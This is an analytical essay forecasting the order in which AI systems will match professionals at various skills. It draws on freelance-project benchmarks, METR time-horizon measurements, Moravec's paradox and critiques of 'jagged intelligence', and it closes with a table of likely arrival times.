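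Freelance work is a harder test of the indicators, because they would have put it fairly late. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid for and measures how often judges find the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

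So a skill can improve very quickly without an answer key. The rise may overstate the underlying change, though, as with other all-or-nothing scores. Suppose a typical project has 20 requirements, the agent has to meet them all, and its mistakes are independent. Improving from 83 to 96 per cent on each requirement would be enough to raise its score from about 2.5 to 44 per cent.

Benchmarks still suggest that AI improves faster at skills whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not have sped up for skills whose answers are harder to check. Progress on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, did not accelerate in the same way. One possible reason is that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on its kind of setup, but there was also only about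 a year of earlier data to compare with.

### How long a task models can manage

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. They timed experts on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to models. In outline, METR then fits the curve

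probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of eight hours will complete half of eight-hour tasks, 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and 89 per cent of one-hour tasks. The horizon measures how much human work a model can replace. The model itself usually works much faster.

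The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, 27 hours would become about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. Small gains in reliability at each step and a model's ability to notice and repair its own mistakes both make such growth possible.

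The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. With the same margin of error, an estimated horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

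Such wide margins make it easy to revise a forecast too soon. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, though the two aren't strictly comparable because METR's new tasks are harder.

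Agents can handle much shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, by OpenAI's figures, agents completed 46 per cent of jobs in its own research that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests they succeed half the time on jobs of around three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. The same agents completed 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in the software that runs trained models. Code is much easier to test than a research idea, so checkable answers are evidently not enough for agents to succeed.

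Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. Horizons estimated from the models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This standard is very sensitive to impossible tasks, as Naam discusses. If nobody can do one job in five, perhaps because an employee described it badly, no model will reach 80 per cent at any length. The comparison at 50 per cent is less sensitive to impossible tasks and still shows a wide gap, so models should manage tidy tasks well before messy ones of the same length.

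### Moravec's paradox

Another way to rank skills starts from evolution. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that formal reasoning is easy to build into a computer, while perception and movement are hard. Erdil (2024) gives an example in the Epoch AI essay *Moravec's paradox and its implications*: computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline each cat in a photograph as well as people can until the 2010s.

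Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had longer to improve the older skills. Erdil develops this in three steps:

1. The brain performs the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, so thirty years of life come to about 10²³ to 10²⁵. Chinchilla's training run in 2022 falls within that range, and newer models also see far more data than a person does. If people are still better at something, the brain must have a better method for it.
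2. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, far too few to specify 100 trillion connections between brain cells. Evolution must therefore have improved the brain's design and its ways of learning, while each person's experience sets the connections.
3. Evolution will have improved a method most if the skill is old and if being better at it led to more surviving offspring. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Language is fairly new, and advanced mathematics is newer still.

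Evolution has made nearly everyone good at the old skills, so people differ less in them. Erdil suggests that the wider the gap between an average person and the best, after equal training, the sooner AI should match the skill. Erdil therefore expects AI to match humans early in abstract mathematics, scientific research, software engineering, novels, music, digital art and parts of senior management. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come later because their work requires dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person too, but they don't have the same protection.

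Erdil was right about mathematics and software, but the guide does worse on the abilities that came late. Nearly every adult can follow a simple false-belief story, while few people can draw a syntax tree even after a lesson, so the guide implies that models should have learned to draw the trees first. Yet GPT-4 passed the false-belief test in 2023, more than a year before o1-preview could usually draw the trees. However, a written story tests only the verbal part of an old social skill, and models did much worse when they had to cooperate with a partner who knew less than they did.

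Erdil's guide and the five indicators disagree about novels, which makes novels the best case for comparing them. Erdil expects AI to match human novelists early, because libraries are full of examples and great novelists are far better than average ones. The indicators suggest this will happen later, because a novel is long, has no correct answer to check it against and has to please particular readers.

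### Skills that are still behind

Physical dexterity is hard to train both by trial and error and from recorded examples. A camera can often show whether a robot has tightened a bolt, but each attempt takes time and may break something, while a program can test thousands of solutions to an equation in the same time. Recorded examples are also poor, because text and video seldom show how hard to grip or push. Erdil's argument supports the view that AI will match human dexterity late, but it doesn't include a date.

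AI has better prospects of matching human visual and spatial judgement. Models trained on captioned pictures struggled mainly because captions rarely give positions or numbers. Developers can commission more detailed captions, or generate scenes with a program that records where everything is. By 2025, the best reasoning models could also interpret most *New Yorker* cartoons well. The remaining gap seems to be due more to a lack of examples than to the lack of a method, though tasks that combine looking with acting may take longer.

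Learning on the job is harder to assess. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so anything it learns about an employer has to fit into its prompt or into notes it can reread. In Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from the first half of 2025, a group that included staff from AI companies expected learning and memory to be among the last barriers. One example was a support specialist who must keep up with new features and faults in a company's software. Few such careers leave a public record, and it may take months to see whether the specialist has learned well.

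That essay also shows why lists of this kind should be treated with caution. It listed managing complexity as another missing ability, including writing code that fits a large existing program, and agents have since become much better at long software tasks. It opens with Jack Morris's remark that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan a weekend trip to Boston. AI has since solved the hypothesis. A mathematician commenting on the essay had objected that proving it would also require judgement, memory and insight. Either models have more of these abilities than the list implied, or a proof doesn't require them.

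Long collaboration requires both learning on the job and working with other people. A colleague has to remember who knows what, notice when a plan has stopped working, and ask for help at the right time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. The Remote Labor Index doesn't measure long collaboration either, because it scores finished projects, not working relationships that last for years.

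Models still lag behind people at producing original work of the highest quality in most fields where it can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at designing tests, where METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating evidently doesn't guarantee that METR would use a model's designs.

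Experimental History's 2026 essay *Infinite midwit* argues that larger models will be no better at such work. It distinguishes objective intelligence, which solves problems with clear answers, from subjective intelligence, which includes taste and knowing how to live. The author, a writer who admits having a stake in the matter, finds AI prose correct but lifeless, and reasons that developers can't reduce this fault, even with larger models, because they can't measure it.

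The caption experiments show that this goes too far, because training on readers' votes did teach models to tell good captions from mediocre ones. But no model has yet been shown to reliably write jokes as good as the contest's winners. Even according to the essay, a breakthrough could come if someone found a way of "hardening the squishy problems", so the remaining disagreement is the narrower one of how much of taste people can measure.

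### Will the remaining gaps close?

One view is that these gaps will close as the earlier ones did. Its supporters can point to past doubts that AI progress has overtaken, and to AI's growing role in AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. At that pace, several years of progress could happen in one or two.

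This evidence has two weaknesses. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't examine it. The public estimate also rests largely on an index of benchmarks, which can't show whether progress is speeding up on skills that have no benchmark. The gaps known to have closed are likewise a biased sample, because people could see a gap close only where someone had built a test.

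In people, being good at one skill usually predicts being good at similar ones. Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that this doesn't hold for language models, which may solve a hard problem and then get an easy variation wrong. One of her examples is a word problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are rather small. The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 190, but every model that researchers at Apple tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like this.

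Mitchell attributes this brittleness to models learning mostly by predicting text, whereas people explore the world with their bodies and care what happens. She adds that a model can score well on a benchmark by using the wrong method. For example, one network was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had often measured the malignant ones.

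Recent proofs weaken one part of Mitchell's case. Models may have memorised the answers to old test questions, but they can't have memorised the proof of an open problem. Her argument about jobs has held up better. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Mitchell writes that ten years later AI had replaced no radiologists and there was a shortage of them. This is better evidence of how much else radiologists do than of whether AI can read a scan, and OpenAI's internal figures support the same conclusion.

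Ruan and colleagues found that general ability explains most of the differences between models' benchmark scores, so a model that is better than its rivals at one thing is usually better at others. A single model can still fail in odd ways, and Mitchell's claim about neighbouring skills is about those failures.

If the gaps are temporary, small changes to a question should matter less as models improve, as they did between davinci-003 and GPT-4 on Kosinski's stories. If they reflect a difference in kind, a determined search should keep finding simple failures, like those Sclar's program found in GPT-4o. Running the same search on each new generation of models would show whether such failures are becoming rarer or only harder to find.

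### A rough order

The table lists skills roughly in the order AI seems likely to match good professionals. Confidence refers to a skill's place in that order. Dates are much less certain, and there is too little evidence to give even a wide range of dates for the last four skills.

| Skill | Indicators | Current evidence | Likely arrival | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving stated mathematical problems | Nearly all favourable | Proofs of famous open problems | Already here | High |
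| Forecasting public events | Checkable, short, well recorded | Statistical tie with a professional team | Now or within about two years | Fairly high |
| Well-defined computer work lasting days | Often checkable, but long | 27-hour tasks at METR; 41.3% of freelance projects; 46% of two-to-four-hour jobs at OpenAI | One to three years | Medium |
| Visual and spatial judgement | Often checkable; developers can make examples | Good at cartoons; older open models weak on position and counting | One to five years | Low to medium |
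| Learning on the job | Slow to check, few public records | Mostly expert opinion from 2025 | Later | Low |
| Long collaboration with people | Very long, depends on particular people | People still set priorities at OpenAI | Later | Low |
| Original work of the highest quality, outside mathematics | Hard to check, depends on taste | METR found no AI-designed test useful | Later, at different times in different fields | Low |
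| Physical dexterity | Checks are slow, recordings incomplete | Fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots | Later | Low to medium |

Physical dexterity could move up several places if practice in simulation carries over well to real robots, because a simulator can easily check attempts and supply unlimited examples. Learning on the job could move up just as quickly if written notes can adequately replace changes to a model's parameters. Original work would move up more slowly, since a company training for it would first have to find enough good judges who agree.
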